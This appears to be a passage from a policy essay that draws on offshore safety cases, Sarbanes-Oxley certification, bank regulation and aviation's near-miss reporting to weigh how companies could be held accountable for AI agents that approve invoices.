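Norway also sharply reduced its larger leaks in the 2000s, although it does not require a regulator to accept a safety case for each platform. Good regulation and pressure from the industry may therefore matter more than the safety case itself.

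Inspections give another reason for caution. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE examined the maintenance of safety equipment on nearly 100 British installations. It found wide differences, with some in poor condition, although all needed an accepted safety case to operate. Leveson and Wilkinson both accept that there are few rigorous studies, so the evidence is compatible with a large benefit or almost none.

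An invoice agent would be much easier to study than a platform. A platform operator may go decades without a disaster that tests its safety case, but a company can test an agent overnight with 200 fake invoices. A regulator or insurer could require safety cases from some customers before others and compare their losses a year later, though companies would have to report those losses honestly. Agents are also updated often, which makes their safety cases go out of date but gives researchers many chances to see whether anyone revises them.

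### What officers do when they have to sign

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States to certify their financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The law is a useful comparison for AI agents because the harm from false reports is purely financial.

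Requiring executives to sign for their companies' accounts may itself have changed little. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of nearly 950 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem compared companies whose executives signed on time with those whose executives did not, and found that investors hardly reacted. Hirtle, however, found that the share prices of banks rose when their executives signed. Share prices reflect what investors believed about the accounts, so neither study shows whether the accounts became more accurate.

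Cohen, Dey and Lys found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers had increasingly used accounting estimates to make profits look better, for instance by assuming that more customers would pay their bills. After the Act they did this less, but they made more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, to reach the same profit targets. Auditors can challenge an estimate much more easily than a decision to spend less on research.

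Officers could respond to accountability for AI agents in the same way. If they have to certify that a person approved every large payment, they will make sure that the log contains an approval for each one. They may then save money on what the certificate doesn't cover, such as the time clerks have to check each invoice. A certificate about the results of fake-invoice tests would be harder to satisfy without checking invoices properly.

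Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers on the Act in 2014. They concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but found only weak evidence that the Act was the cause. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, so the effect of the signature is hard to separate from the effects of these other changes.

There is even less evidence that Britain's Senior Managers regime, under which regulators fined TSB's chief information officer, works. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. The evaluation did not compare banks under the regime with similar banks outside it, or establish whether customers suffered fewer outages or losses.

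NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, is too new for a study of its results. Surveys by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, suggest that boards are more likely to approve security measures than to take security training, which takes more of a director's time. Neither figure measures whether the company became more secure, and an annual course would soon be out of date for a company whose AI agent changes every week.

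### How aviation stopped blaming the pilot

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots kept raising the landing gear just after landing, which dropped the plane onto the runway. The official explanation was pilot error. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that in some aircraft the landing gear lever was next to the wing flap lever and felt the same. He put a small wheel on the end of the landing gear lever and a wedge on the end of the flap lever. American rules still require airliners to have a wheel-shaped knob for the landing gear and a flap-shaped one for the flaps.

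In 1947, Fitts and Jones collected 460 accounts of mistakes pilots had made with aircraft controls. In about half of them, the pilot had confused one control with another. A pilot who had learned one type of aircraft could easily grab the wrong lever in another because the main engine levers were in a different order, and punishing the pilot would not have changed that order.

Permission prompts have a similar flaw. A request to read a file and a request to delete the only backup often appear in the same box, with the "approve" button in the same place. After fifty harmless requests, a person can click it without looking. A provider could make irreversible actions look different and require a different response, such as typing the supplier's name.

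Designers have to hear about mistakes before they can design against them. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The American aviation authority set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA removes the names and publishes reports so that others can learn from them. It has received more than two million reports.

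Nobody can say how many accidents the reporting system prevented, because better engines, navigation, training and warning systems made flying safer over the same decades. The number of reports does not show how often mistakes happen either, because people choose what to report. The system is valuable because engineers and airlines can use it to find a dangerous procedure before it kills anyone.

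Much of this would work well for agents. A clerk who almost approved a false invoice could report it without fear of losing their job, and the provider could change the screen for every customer within days, whereas aircraft makers often need years to change a cockpit. Whoever collects the reports should probably be independent of both the employer and the provider, since either could use them to protect itself. The collector should also publish them without names, so that they are not kept from the public like the FDA's hidden reports.

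A pilot has a strong reason to be careful even without the threat of punishment, because a serious mistake may be fatal. An accounts clerk risks nothing comparable, and neither does the engineer who designs the approval screen. Aviation's success with confidential reports therefore does not show that companies can do without accountability for carelessness, though it does show why an employer should treat someone who honestly reports a near miss differently from a clerk who never opens the invoices.
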